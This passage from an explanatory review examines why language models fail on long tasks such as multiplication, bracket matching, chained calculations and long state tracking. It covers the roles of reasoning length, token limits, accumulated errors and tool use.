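When Altabaa and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same prompts with a medium level of reasoning, it solved most tasks up to size 128, including parity. The exceptions were matching brackets, binary addition, and checking whether three given positions in a bit string all hold a one.

The bracket result may reflect the answer format more than the model's ability to handle brackets. For each string, the model had to list every symbol that could legally follow each prefix. A string with 128 pairs of brackets requires 257 such lists, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. In binary addition, the model used up its token allowance on 3 to 25 per cent of problems, depending on the format. Excluding those answers raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some middle sizes, but did not change the verdict that the model had failed.

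Longer reasoning may also explain the best recent result in multiplication. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures the size of a problem by its load, which is the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. If no digit is zero, two 4-digit numbers have a load of 8 × 8 = 64, two 5-digit numbers have a load of 100, and two 10-digit numbers have a load of 400.

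For problems written in numerals, the fitted accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 fell to 50 per cent at a load of about 70. The curve for GPT-5.4 gives 99.5 per cent for multiplying two 3-digit numbers, 68 per cent for two 4-digit numbers and less than 1 per cent for two 5-digit numbers. As with GPT-4's multiplication scores, a constant error rate per single-digit product can't explain the drop, because it would leave accuracy at about 99 per cent for two 4-digit numbers.

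Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to a load of 100 and began to fail only at about 360, as in 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour on each set of problems, while the others took minutes. The study did not compare the same model with reasoning on and off, so other differences between the models may also have contributed to the result.

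Models can still fail on longer problems when asked to write out their steps. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) told seven mostly older models, with 8 to 235 billion parameters, to solve algebra problems step by step. All seven could add up 12 products of single digits, such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5, but their accuracy collapsed between 20 and 30 products. In another test, where each calculation used the result of the one before, no model got any 12-step problem right.

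Patil and colleagues attribute the collapse on sums of products to a limit on how many results attention can hold at once, but a model that writes out its work can keep a running total and needs to hold only one number. Accumulated errors also don't explain the results on chained calculations, because they would cause a gradual decline, and GPT-4o mini got every problem right at four steps and none at five. The cause could be something the models learned or something in the test, such as a limit on answer length.

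The same study shows that a long problem does not always need a long calculation. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add up 300 copies of the same number by treating the sum as a multiplication.

### Frontier models on long state tracking

The StateBench team also tested four recent commercial models: Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The models had to write the final state themselves instead of choosing among five options, so chance accuracy was close to zero rather than 20 per cent. All four did well on set-once and overwrite problems, but on increment and swap problems their accuracy fell to chance once the inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

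All four versions of a problem have the same pattern of assignments. So if the models can still find a variable's latest value in a long input, the main difficulty must be combining many updates rather than reading a long input.

That does not prove that the models use a shortcut. The benchmark's statistics imply 15 to 25 tokens per assignment, so these inputs contain roughly 400 to 4,000 assignments. Even a sound procedure that made one error in every thousand steps would be right only about 2 per cent of the time after 4,000 steps. Measuring accuracy at each step would help to distinguish a shortcut from accumulated errors, but the published results cover only final states.

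The team calls the four systems reasoning models but does not report how much reasoning they used, what token limit applied or whether they could run code. The scores therefore don't fit clearly into any of the three test conditions. The models failed in the team's set-up, but this doesn't show that they would fail if they could write and run a program.

### Using tools

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a language model computes MD5 through a chain of 196 tool calls, where later calls depend on earlier results. MD5 is a standard procedure that turns a file into a short code. The researchers present the outcome as evidence against the view that accumulated errors must ruin long tasks.

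To complete a chain of 196 steps correctly 90 per cent of the time, a system can make only about one mistake in 1,900 steps. Where language models did the arithmetic, the researchers made it reliable by voting, in which the system solves the same step several times and keeps the most common answer. If a single attempt is wrong 1 per cent of the time, only 14 per cent of 196-step chains would be free of errors without voting, compared with about 94 per cent with three independent attempts at each step. The benefit is smaller if the attempts tend to make the same mistake.

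A calculator removes arithmetic errors, but the model still has to copy the numbers into it correctly. In a 500-digit number, each digit occurs about 50 times, followed by different digits, and Veitsman and colleagues found copying errors in text with this kind of repetition. They suggest using a program to copy such text. Software that passes the original file directly to the tool also avoids these errors.

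### How much the failures matter

Large models may still use the same shortcuts as small ones. The fine-tuning results for GPT-2 and the place-matching shortcut support this view, as does the open models' failure on swaps. The evidence is less direct for frontier models because these studies did not examine their internal computations. A low score on a long problem may come from a shortcut, a small error rate or a token limit.

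The opposing view is that reasoning and tools make these failures unimportant in practice. This is largely right for exact arithmetic if the model can run code on the original numbers. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often use tools for larger calculations, and that language models have helped solve open problems in mathematics despite being unreliable at arithmetic without tools.

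The argument is weaker when the updates are scattered through ordinary text, such as a long record of who moved where. The model must then turn each sentence into a correct instruction before a program can help, and missing or misreading one sentence can change the final state. Written reasoning also takes time and uses tokens, and the same network still has to generate each token. The relevant score for such jobs comes from a test with the same wording, tools and token limit as the job, at the longest length the job requires.
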